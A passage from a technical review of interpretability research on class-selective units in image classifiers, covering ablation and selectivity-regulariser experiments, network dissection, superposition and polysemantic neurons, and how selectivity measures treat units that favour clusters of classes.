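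How much a class depends on single units also varies with training. Zhou and colleagues retrained the network with dropout in the last convolutional layer, which randomly switches off half of its units for each training batch. Removing any one unit then did much less damage to every class, and the retrained network's overall accuracy was only 2% lower. Batch normalisation also reduced the damage. Some of the specialisation in the original AlexNet therefore came from how it was trained, and a network could do nearly as well without it.

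*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found a mix of units; some matter for most classes, some only for specific classes, and some not at all.

### Training networks to have less selectivity

Ablation has two weaknesses as a test of whether selectivity matters. If several units do the same job, removing one has little effect even if the job is essential. Ablation also shows only what a trained network loses when a unit is removed, not whether the network had to develop selective units during training.

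Leavitt and Morcos avoided both problems by changing the training itself. They added a term for selectivity to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_c y_c \log \hat y_c \;-\; \alpha\, \mu_{\text{SI}},$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\hat y_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. The term $\mu_{\text{SI}}$ is the average selectivity index of the units in each layer, averaged over the layers so that wide layers don't dominate. Because training minimises the loss, a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive $\alpha$ encourages it. The output layer is exempt.

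They trained an 18-layer ResNet on Tiny ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64-by-64-pixel images. They also trained a 20-layer ResNet and a network much like VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. For each setting, they trained 20 networks with different random starting weights. The table gives the main results, with changes in accuracy relative to $\alpha = 0$ for the two CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
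|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| ResNet18 | −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| ResNet18 | −3 | 0.12 | about the same as at 0 |
| ResNet18 | +5 | raised | about 25% |
| ResNet20 | 0 | 0.22 | baseline |
| ResNet20 | −1 | 0.07 | slightly lower |
| ResNet20 | stronger negative | about 0.01 | about 2 points lower |
| ResNet20 | +0.7 | raised | 5 points lower |
| VGG-16 type | 0 | 0.35 | baseline |
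| VGG-16 type | negative | 0.07 | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG-16 type | stronger negative | 0.03 | about 1 point lower |

In the Tiny ImageNet network, every value of $\alpha$ tested from −0.1 to −2.5 improved accuracy. Accuracy fell below its original level only when mean selectivity dropped to around 0.10 or less. Lowering selectivity in the CIFAR-10 networks did not improve accuracy but reduced it very little. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks, even at +0.1, the smallest positive value tested.

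The strongest evidence for the by-product view is that networks with a mean index of 0.07 can still classify CIFAR-10 pictures almost as well as ordinary networks. At that index, a typical unit is only about 15% more active for the class it responds to most than for the other classes on average.

### Could the selectivity be hidden?

A network might satisfy the new term without really giving up selectivity. For example, suppose one unit responds only to ships and another only to trucks. The network could replace them with two mixed units that each respond to both classes, but in different proportions. Each mixed unit would have a lower index, but the next layer could recover the original signals by taking weighted sums.

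Leavitt and Morcos tested for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, a method for comparing two sets of activations that ignores rotations and similar rearrangements. If lowering selectivity had only rearranged the activations, low-selectivity networks should differ from ordinary networks no more than they differ from one another. They differed more from ordinary networks than from one another at every strength except the weakest one in the Tiny ImageNet network.

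They then searched for the rotation of each layer's activations that made them most class-selective. This maximum fell as they discouraged selectivity more strongly, so the networks had lost selectivity, not just moved it from single units to combinations of units.

In the last two convolutional layers of both ResNets, however, the maximum was almost the same at every strength. Class-selective signals had apparently remained in these layers but were spread over combinations of units. That still counts against the idea that single units need class preferences, but it also means the experiment removed much less class information from the end of the network than the average index suggests.

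Further checks concerned the networks trained to be more selective:

- Some units in the 20-layer ResNet stopped responding to any picture. Leavitt and Morcos replaced the ReLU with a version that lets units recover, which eliminated these dead units but did not prevent the fall in accuracy.
- A unit can obtain a high index by staying silent for nearly every picture. But at $\alpha = 0.7$, when accuracy in the 20-layer ResNet had already dropped by 5 points, most units still responded to more than 80% of the pictures.
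- The result might depend on the index. A second measure, the share of the most common class among the pictures that activate a unit most, changed in much the same way, except at large positive values of $\alpha$ in the 20-layer ResNet.

Leavitt and Morcos also applied the term to only part of the network. Discouraging selectivity in the first three layers improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet and had little or no effect on CIFAR-10. Discouraging it in the last three layers improved accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by less than half a point, and only at weak settings, and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Class preference therefore seems easier to remove without losing accuracy in early layers than near the output, though encouraging more of it in the last three layers did not help.

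### Effects on damaged and manipulated pictures

*On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* shows that changing class preference affects the rest of the network's behaviour, which should not happen if the preference were a pure by-product. In this companion study, Leavitt and Morcos tested their ResNets on two kinds of altered image.

The first kind had ordinary defects, such as motion blur or changed brightness. Networks with less selectivity classified these more accurately, by up to 4 percentage points on average for Tiny ImageNet. Part of that gain could reflect their higher accuracy on clean pictures, so Leavitt and Morcos also divided accuracy on damaged pictures by accuracy on clean ones. By this measure, low selectivity still helped with 12 of 15 kinds of defect on Tiny ImageNet and 15 of 19 on CIFAR-10.

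The second kind were adversarial examples, pictures with small changes calculated to make a particular network fail. Networks with less selectivity did worse on these. Their outputs also changed more when the input changed slightly, which would make them easier to attack. Neither high nor low selectivity is therefore best for every purpose, and test accuracy alone does not show everything that selectivity affects.

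Later work on features suggests something similar. In the toy models of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), networks became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as more features shared the same units, and training them to resist such examples reduced the sharing. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that features responding to a single natural concept do better on robustness tasks than mixed ones. Neither result directly tests the companion study, because a concept such as "wheel" is not a class.

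### Selective units early in training

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is puzzling that they develop so many. To investigate why, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, studied how selectivity changes during training. They trained 50-layer ResNets, which consist of four successive modules, on ImageNet for 90 epochs (full passes through the training pictures).

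Selectivity rose sharply in all four modules during the first epoch. Within a few epochs it fell and settled at a lower level in the first three modules, but it stayed high in the last. Ranadive and colleagues describe the selective units that remain in the first three modules after training as vestiges of this early phase.

They then removed units in order from most to least selective and compared the damage with that from removing units in random order. In the first three modules of a fully trained network, random removal did more damage, in line with the results of Morcos and colleagues. Removing selective units did more harm early in training than later, especially in the third module, but still less than random removal. In the last module, removing selective units did more damage than random removal throughout training.

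To test whether the early rise matters, they discouraged selectivity in the first three modules with $\alpha = -20$, far stronger than the values that left accuracy intact on Tiny ImageNet. Networks that had this term from the start learned much less well. Those in which it began at epoch 1 or epoch 5 did almost as well as ordinary networks, so the harm came from suppressing selectivity during the first epoch. With $\alpha = -1$, the starting time made little difference.

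Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the network behaves almost like a single linear layer at first, so later layers can take crude class signals directly from earlier ones. The activations of early and late modules were indeed very similar in the first epochs and much less so afterwards. They acknowledge that this explanation is speculative. A penalty this strong may disrupt the start of training in other ways, and the affected networks predicted a few classes too often.

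Another of their results weakens the claim that early selectivity is essential. When they lifted the penalty on selectivity after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, so either it didn't need the early rise or the rise could happen later. Encouraging selectivity in the early epochs also harmed learning.

### Causal studies since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the regulariser experiment on newer image classifiers. Recent work has mostly returned to switching off parts of the network, often in groups. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) still lists both 2018 ablation studies among the closest earlier work.

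Newer experiments confirm that single elements are usually dispensable. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied an aircraft classifier using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Suppressing any one of eight selected features never changed the classifier's answer. In a language model, *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating one unit had a negligible effect because many other units carried the same feature. The paper concludes that researchers will underestimate a feature's importance unless they remove it from all the units that carry it at the same time.

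Removing groups of units has much clearer effects. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet images without labels (*Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, 2024). They used separate images to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words, then trained a readout for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Switching off each of the four groups impaired recognition of a different set of classes. Across all 1,000 classes, the correlation between the impairments from two groups averaged only 0.02.

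This is close to a causal test of preference for groups of classes. But the researchers chose broad categories (faces, bodies, scenes and words), and the groups of units were large. In one layer, more than a third of all units belonged to one of the four groups. The result shows that many units with a shared preference matter collectively, but not how much any single unit narrows down the class.

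Other studies also found that removing selective units or circuits affects performance. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition and left other categories largely intact. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) traced groups of connected nodes that represent a concept in three vision transformers. Removing such a group lowered accuracy by 34 points on average, while removing the same number of random nodes lowered it by less than one. The example closest to a small cluster of labels comes from audio. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) identified 26 units specific to both classical music and jazz, and removing them affected classification more than removing random units did.

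However, strong activation remains an unreliable sign of importance. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the components that drive the answer differ from the most active features, some of which count against it. The effects of removing units can also mislead. Konyrbaev, Lukac and colleagues (2025) note in *Task-specific CNN size reduction through content-specific pruning* that removing the filters that respond least to a chosen class can improve accuracy for some classes while overall accuracy falls. This may be because the removed filters had been supporting rival classes.

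The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of the by-product view. A network rarely depends on any particular selective unit, and once training is under way, its early and middle layers can work with very little selectivity. But near the output, groups of units that prefer the same classes do help the network recognise those classes.

### What this means for clusters of labels

None of these experiments directly tests the claim of Kanter's group, because the selectivity index compares the class a unit responds to most strongly with all the others. On the cluster account, the three-label filter is working exactly as expected, and its index of 0.64 does not mean that it is partly useless.

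Discouraging selectivity also indirectly discourages clusters. If a CIFAR-10 unit has an index of 0.07 and three equally favoured classes, it can be only about 20% more active for those three than for the other seven. A network of such units would have no sharp preference for small groups of classes. The VGG-16 type of network reached an average index of 0.07 with a loss of half a point of accuracy, which weakens the claim that clean clusters explain its accuracy. But the index is averaged over layers, and the last layers of the ResNets kept their class information in combinations of units. Measuring the single-unit matrices of these networks would show whether the clusters had gone.

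Encouraging selectivity instead pushes the index from 0.64 towards 1, and so moves units from three favourite classes towards one. Accuracy fell, as expected if units that respond to a small cluster of classes work better than units that specialise in one. This is only weak evidence, because any strong additional requirement can interfere with learning the task.

A more direct test would compare two penalties. One would reduce the gap between a unit's responses to its first- and third-ranked classes, which would discourage single-class units but not clusters of three. The other would reduce the gap between the third and fourth, which would make the cluster less distinct from other classes. If networks rely on clusters of about three classes, the second penalty should do considerably more harm than the first.

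## The view that units detect features which several classes share

If a unit detects a visible feature such as fur, wheels or water, the classes it seems to specialise in are those whose images contain that feature most often. A wheel detector illustrates how this would look in a single-unit matrix.

Suppose a filter in layer 13 of VGG-16 has an activation of 1 when a picture shows a wheel and 0 otherwise. Its mean activation for a class is then the share of that class's pictures that show a wheel. Suppose also that this share is 90% for automobiles, 85% for trucks, 30% for airplanes and almost zero for the other seven classes, and that the filter's readout weights are proportional to these shares.

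After division by the largest entry, the four entries for automobile and truck lie between 0.89 and 1. Airplane falls outside the cluster because its diagonal entry is only 0.11, but its four entries with automobile and truck are between 0.31 and 0.33, just over the threshold of 0.3. Kanter's group would therefore record one cluster of two labels and four noise elements, even though the filter detects a single feature perfectly.

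Finding a cluster is therefore not evidence against shared features. Unlike the voting argument of Kanter's group, the shared-feature view predicts that the classes in a cluster should have something visible in common.

### Matching units to things in pictures

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared units with visual concepts instead of labels. They used pictures in which people had marked, pixel by pixel, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. For each unit $k$, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The region of a picture above this level is the unit's mask $M_k(x)$. They then measured how well the mask matches the region $L_c(x)$ that shows concept $c$:

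$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The score, called intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counted as a detector of a concept if it scored above 0.04. This threshold is generous, because if the mask and the concept cover equally large areas, an overlap of about 8% is enough. A unit can therefore count as a detector even when most of its mask lies outside the concept.

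The method does show that single units have a special role. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, mixing the units while keeping all the information. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. A lenient threshold can't explain this fall, because the same threshold was used for the rotated directions.

A later study by Bau and others, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), examined the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on 365 kinds of scene. Units in that layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Kanter's group found clusters of three labels in the same layer of the same architecture, but used smaller pictures and very different labels.

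The study also tested how removing units affects the network's recognition of particular scenes. In a balanced test of ski resorts against other scenes, where guessing gives 50%, the network was right 81.4% of the time. Removing the four most important units lowered its accuracy to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. With only those 20 kept and the other 492 removed, accuracy was still 77.7%. The most important units responded to things such as snow, mountains, trees and houses, none of which is unique to ski resorts.

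The units that best matched a visual concept tended to be important for many scenes, while units important for only one scene, or none, matched concepts less well. This favours shared features over single-class units fairly directly. The bed and waterfall units described earlier fit this pattern, since removing either one made the classifier worse at recognising several scenes that contain that feature.

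Even a unit with a clear concept may have effects that depend on context. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes work on image-generating networks in which switching on "door" units adds a door only where one makes sense, and not in the sky. Other units evidently influence the effect of an active door unit, so a name such as "door" only partly describes what it does.

### Classes that look alike

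If units detect shared features, a network should confuse classes that look alike. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, arranged the errors of ImageNet classifiers in a table of true against predicted classes and ordered the classes by similarity. More than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural things such as plants and animals and one for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. If errors were random, two blocks of equal size would contain only half of them. Each block contained smaller blocks of classes that the networks often confused.

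The groups matched the WordNet hierarchy closely, although training made no use of it. Alsallakh and colleagues found that early layers developed features that separate broad groups of classes after a few passes through the training images, while later layers needed much longer to develop features for individual classes. The researchers cut a network's top-5 error by more than a third by building the hierarchy into its design.

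This is good evidence that related classes share features somewhere in the network. The table of errors doesn't show that single units detect those features, since the network would easily confuse two breeds of dog however its units were arranged.

Clusters in VGG-16 grow slightly with depth, which also fits poorly with the order of learning. They should shrink if early filters represent broad groups of classes and later filters represent single classes. However, noise in the first layers makes the clusters there hard to interpret.

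In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) studied the 2,048 units that feed the output layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used a linear map to convert the activations of these units into settings for StyleGAN-XL, a network that generates realistic pictures. They could then change one unit's activation, generate the corresponding picture, and see how it looked and how the classifier labelled it.

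To find out whether a unit changes one visible property or many, they measured the change in nine parts of the picture, such as ears, legs and snout. For a list $x$ of $k$ changes, they calculated

$$s(x) = \frac{\sqrt{k} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{k} - 1},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. If only the ears change, $s = 1$. If all nine parts change equally, $s = 0$. A few units scored very high, with one changing mainly the length of the legs and another the size of the ears. Other units changed several parts together.

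Wehrheim and colleagues studied five dog breeds, and counted a unit as relevant to a breed if changing the unit shifted the classifier's probability for that breed by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to only one breed, and a few to several. One unit affected every breed except the Border Collie, apparently through properties such as colour and snout length. Across all units, the effects on the probabilities for Chihuahua, Weimaraner and Pug were strongly correlated.

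A single-unit matrix for those breeds would probably show the shared unit as a cluster. But all five classes are dogs, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a unit that groups dogs with ships. The pictures are also synthetic, and the classifier's new prediction depends on what the generator produces. If the linear map changes the colour of a dog along with its snout, the experiment can't show which of the two the unit represents.

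### Units that divide a class

Some features are narrower than a class. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) assumes that a class such as "flowers" contains several natural groups of similar pictures. Carbonnelle used datasets with hierarchical labels and gave the networks only the broad labels. Networks that performed well on new pictures still distinguished orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips in their hidden layers.

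To study how this happens, Carbonnelle trained small fully connected networks on artificial data with known groups. A unit's pre-activation is its weighted sum before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Within a class, training raised the average pre-activation for the groups that already activated the unit most and lowered it for those that activated it least. Carbonnelle calls this "winner-take-most".

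A flower unit might start with an average pre-activation of 0.4 for sunflowers and 0.2 for roses. Training might then move these averages to 1.5 and −0.3, making the unit active for sunflowers and mostly inactive for roses. In the experiment, some units came to separate two groups from the same class more strongly than groups from different classes.

Training on class labels does not directly reward that separation, so Carbonnelle's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that labels are the natural units of what a filter represents. They also make it harder to interpret a cluster from its class names, because a filter that is strongly active for one in three automobiles can have the same average activation as one that is weakly active for all of them. A cluster of automobile, dog and ship might come from brown cars, brown dogs and wooden boats, which share an obvious feature that the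 three classes as a whole do not.

### Polysemantic units and superposition

A polysemantic unit would also produce a cluster, but the labels in it need not be alike. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) uses, is a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a CIFAR-10 network, such a unit could easily have a cluster containing cat and automobile.

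Superposition explains why a network might mix unrelated features. Suppose that a layer has four units, A to D, but needs to represent six features. It can give each feature a different pair of units:

| Feature | Active units |
|---|---|
| wheel | A and B |
| fur | A and C |
| water | A and D |
| wing | B and C |
| leaf | B and D |
| sky | C and D |

The next layer can detect a wheel by adding A and B, subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU. The result is 1 for a wheel and 0 for each of the other five features alone. No information is lost, but unit A is active for wheels, fur and water. If we averaged its activation for each label, unit A would seem to favour a mixture of vehicles, furry animals and ships.

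The arrangement fails when features occur together. An image of a wheel under an open sky activates all four units, so the next layer responds as if all six features were present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely appear together, and two features that never do can safely share a unit whether or not they look alike.

Superposition thus predicts clusters of unrelated labels, but it isn't obvious that a CIFAR-10 network needs superposition. Layer 13 of VGG-16 has 512 filters for ten labels, so it could be short of units only if it represented more than 512 finer features. In that case, removing about 150 randomly chosen filters should lower the network's accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't.

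### Neuron studies in 2026

Several studies in 2026 reopened the question of how many units are polysemantic. Two of them included image models.

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for units that recur in separately trained networks. They showed the same pictures to two vision transformers and correlated every unit of one with every unit of the other. Two units count as a match, or "Rosetta Neurons", if each is the other's most correlated unit. The vision models had between 80 million and 5 billion weights, and they repeated the analysis on language models.

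The number of matched units grew more slowly than model size, in proportion to the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 units. With an exponent of 0.6, this 15-fold increase would raise the number of matched units about fivefold, so their share of all units would fall to about a third of its value in the smallest model.

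Dravid and colleagues explain this by a limited budget for representing features cleanly. Rank the features by importance, so that feature $r$ has importance $w_r \propto r^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. Let $s_r$ be the strength of feature $r$, relative to interference from other features, in the unit that represents it most cleanly. A network with $N$ units then solves

$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N ,$$

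where $\kappa$ sets the budget per unit. In the best solution, a little extra budget must bring the same gain for every feature that receives any. The gain is $w_r/(1+s_r)$, which gives

$$1 + s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} \quad \text{for } r < r_0 ,$$

and $s_r = 0$ for all less important features. The cut-off $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$, more slowly than the network. Larger networks therefore represent more features cleanly, and the most important ones ever more cleanly, while a growing crowd of minor features stays mixed.

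The group tested the prediction for vision by giving an AI model, GPT-5.4, the 20 pictures that activate each unit most and asking whether they show one coherent visual feature. As the models grew, the share of units judged to show one rose among matched units and fell among the rest. Part of this gap comes from how the matched units were selected, because a unit that mixes features in a way peculiar to one network is unlikely to have a match in another. The selection alone does not explain why the gap widens.

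A unit that responds to fur would pass this test and still favour several labels, so the results don't count against the idea that units specialise in clusters of classes. They do suggest checking whether filters that recur across trained copies of VGG-16 favour clusters of similar labels, while the other filters favour mixed ones.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers had misread the best-known examples of polysemantic units. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of these examples in InceptionV1. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata's new reading is that the unit for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain.

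Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost no units in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the improved version. Across versions that differed 300-fold in size, units in smaller networks covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For instance, a smaller network had one car unit where a larger network had separate units for different cars.

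Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to units gradually expanding to detect neighbouring features. In a language model, a unit that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last features in such a sequence can look unrelated even though every step makes sense.

For CIFAR-10, this account predicts clusters such as automobile with truck, or cat with dog, and perhaps chains of labels that each resemble the next. VGG-16 might be an exception because it dates from the same year as InceptionV1, and its late layers may be messy for similar reasons. If so, clusters in a newer network such as EfficientNet-B0 should have labels that are more alike.

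Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the essay. Cammarata presents it as an informal working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of how much researchers understand. The retrained InceptionV1 is the most relevant evidence for image classifiers, but "easily interpretable" is a judgement, and a person who expects a common feature will often find one.

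The other studies concern only language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what a unit adds to the output instead of what activates it. One unit adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

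In layer 13 of VGG-16, too, a filter's contribution always has the same pattern. A filter whose cluster is automobile, dog and ship supports all three labels whenever it is active. If the finding about language models also applied to these filters, almost all such clusters would consist of related labels.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that units in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their units for each word or word fragment, but a greater number of them. Describing every unit would therefore not make it easy to follow how hundreds of them combine.

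### The CIFAR-10 clusters by name

The three-label clusters that Tzach and colleagues give as examples do not look like groups of similar things. The layer-13 filter has a cluster of automobile, dog and ship. The layer-10 filter has one cluster of airplane, deer and truck and another of automobile, bird and dog.

CIFAR-10 has four vehicle classes and six animal classes, and each of the three clusters includes both. None contains an obvious pair such as automobile and truck, cat and dog, or deer and horse. So at least some clusters do not match categories a person would choose.

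These examples are weak evidence about the other filters. Of the 120 possible groups of three labels, 20 contain only animals, four contain only vehicles, and 96, or 80%, are mixed. If each filter's labels were random, the chance that one cluster from each of the two filters would be mixed is 64%. If we include the layer-10 filter's other cluster, which cannot share labels with its first, the chance that all three are mixed is still about 51%.

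Suppose instead that shared features kept most clusters on one side of the divide, so that only one in five was mixed. Two independently chosen clusters would then both be mixed only 4% of the time. If the two examples are a fair sample, they therefore favour unrelated labels by a factor of 16. But Tzach and colleagues chose them to illustrate the shape of the matrices. They may not have considered the class names, in which case their choice introduced no bias, but two filters out of many hundreds are still a tiny sample.

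The names also can't rule out a common feature. Airplanes, deer and trucks may all appear as a large body on thin supports (landing gear, legs or wheels). Automobiles and ships have smooth painted sides, and a dog lying down may have a similar outline at 32 by 32 pixels. Such explanations are easy to invent for almost any three labels, so they aren't trustworthy without a test, though Cammarata's V shape shows that this kind of explanation may occasionally be right.

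### Clusters as an arbitrary code

Alternatively, the labels in a cluster may have nothing in common. The cluster would then work like one column of an error-correcting output code, where only the pattern across many filters identifies the label.

Dietterich and Bakiri, whose 15-bit code for digits appeared earlier, contrasted their error-correcting codes with codes whose columns have a meaning. In a meaningful code for digits, one column might record whether the digit contains a vertical line and another whether it contains a closed curve. Error-correcting codes instead use columns that keep the labels' patterns far apart, and a column may group digits that have no visible property in common.

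Here is a small code with seven labels and seven filters, where a 1 means that the label is in the filter's cluster:

| Filter | automobile | dog | ship | airplane | cat | deer | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
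| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each filter favours a cluster of three labels, and each label belongs to three clusters. Any two labels appear together in exactly one cluster, so their columns differ in four places.

A picture of a ship should activate filters 1, 6 and 7. If filter 6 fails to respond, ship still wins with two votes, from filters 1 and 7. Automobile, dog, cat and deer get one vote each, and airplane and truck get none.

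Swapping the names at the top of the table in any way would not affect how well the code works. Filter 6 happens to favour three vehicles, but the code does not depend on this. The code is superposition applied to labels. Superposition suits labels well because each picture has only one correct label, so confusion between simultaneous features never arises.

It is hard to explain how a filter could learn such a group. Filter 1 has to respond to automobiles but not trucks, and to dogs but not cats. This is much harder than detecting wheels or fur, because the filter has to separate similar-looking classes while grouping dissimilar ones. An early layer could hardly do this, since it has access only to small local patterns.

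The arbitrary code is most plausible in the last few layers, where there is the least for superposition to explain. A readout on layer 10 already classifies 94% of pictures correctly, so a simple weighted sum can recover much of the information that separates cats from dogs. A filter in layer 11, 12 or 13 can then combine this information in almost any way. Something would still have to make training favour arbitrary groups of classes over single labels, since training favours single labels under the theory of neural collapse and its assumptions.

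### Measurements that could separate the two

The most useful measurement would be how often each pair of labels shares a cluster. If each of the 512 filters in layer 13 has one cluster of three labels, the layer contains 1,536 pairs. There are 45 possible pairs of labels, so each would occur about 34 times if the clusters were random. Tzach and colleagues report that single labels appear about equally often, but some pairs could still occur far more often than others.

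One would then compare the counts with an independent measure of similarity, such as how often a different kind of network confuses the two labels. If units detect shared features, similar labels should occur together more than 34 times. For example, if cat and dog shared 60 clusters, fur or head shape would be a natural explanation.

An arbitrary code gives no reason to expect similar classes to share more clusters than chance would produce, and a well-designed code might make them share fewer. Filters that favour both cat and dog can't help to tell them apart, so a network that needs many filters for its hardest distinctions should put cat and dog in different clusters. Cat and dog might then share only 15 clusters. A positive relation between similarity and shared clusters would support the view that units detect shared features, a negative one would support a code that training had fitted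 to the task, and no relation would suggest arbitrary groups.

A simpler version would count the clusters across the whole layer that mix animals and vehicles. With 512 random groups of three, 80% are expected to be mixed, with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points if the filters are independent. A share of 60% would be strong evidence for shared features. Some departure from chance is likely, because the attention heads collected whole superclasses of CIFAR-100. But those heads were groups of 64 nodes in a transformer, and single filters may behave differently.

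Both counts need several networks, because filters in one network do not develop independently. The four copies of VGG-16 that Tzach and colleagues trained could also be used to test whether the same clusters recur. If units detect shared features, many of the same clusters should appear in all four copies, because all four learned from the same pictures. Clusters that training settles on by accident should differ from copy to copy. Recurrence alone wouldn't settle the question, since a code that keeps cats and dogs in separate clusters could do so in every copy. Checking whether similar classes share clusters more or less often than dissimilar ones would identify that case.

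The last test would take the filter that favours automobiles, dogs and ships and compare the pictures in each class that activate it strongly with those that barely activate it. If the filter detects a feature, the same visible difference should separate the two groups in all three classes, and editing that feature out of the pictures should lower the activation in each. If the filter encodes labels, it should respond most to the pictures that the network finds easiest to identify as an automobile, a dog or a ship, and no single edit should lower the activation in all three classes.

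## Which measures can tell a cluster of classes from a single class?

Inspecting a filter's pictures is slow, so researchers usually summarise each unit's specialisation in a number. Some of these numbers hardly differ between a unit that responds to one class and a unit that responds to three. Five hypothetical units in a CIFAR-10 network show where each measure goes wrong. They do not activate for any picture not mentioned here, and the test set has 1,000 pictures of each class.

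- The **ship unit** has an activation of 1 for every ship.
- The **even trio** has an activation of 1 for every automobile, dog and ship.
- The **graded trio** has an activation of 2.0 for every automobile, 1.8 for every ship and 1.5 for every dog.
- The **five-class unit** has an activation of 1 for every picture of five classes.
- The **rare-ship unit** has an activation of 1 for only ten of the 1,000 ships.

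### The selectivity index rises with the number of classes

Suppose a unit is equally active for $k$ of $C$ classes and silent for the rest. The class selectivity index sets the mean for its favourite class, here 1, against the average for the others, here $(k-1)/(C-1)$, which gives

$$\text{SI} = \frac{C-k}{C+k-2}.$$

The even trio scores 7/11 = 0.64. The same unit would score 97/101 = 0.96 in a network with 100 classes and 0.996 in one with 1,000. It would still respond to three classes, but the added classes, to which it does not respond, would lower the average. A score of 0.64 could therefore mean that a unit responds to three classes out of 10, 23 out of 100 or 223 out of 1,000.

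This helps explain why Gale and colleagues concluded that the index gives misleadingly high estimates of selectivity in AlexNet, which distinguishes 1,000 classes. With that many classes, a unit that is equally active for 53 of them still scores 0.90, and one that is equally active for 83 scores 0.85. Either unit would score just as high for its second class as for its first.

The index is therefore a poor way to compare clusters across datasets as different as those in *Towards a universal mechanism for successful deep learning*. A unit that favours two labels out of 10 has an index of 0.80, while one that favours four out of 1,000 has 0.994. From the index alone, the second unit would seem more specialised, although its cluster is twice as large.

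### How much information a unit carries

With ten equally likely labels, the uncertainty about a picture's label is initially $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits. If the even trio is on, three labels remain and the uncertainty falls by 1.74 bits. If the even trio is off, seven labels remain and the uncertainty falls by 0.51 bits. The unit is on for 30% of the pictures, so its mutual information, the weighted average of the two gains, is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51 = 0.88 bits.

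| Classes that switch the unit on | Bits gained when on | Bits gained when off | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 1.74 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0 | n/a | 0 |

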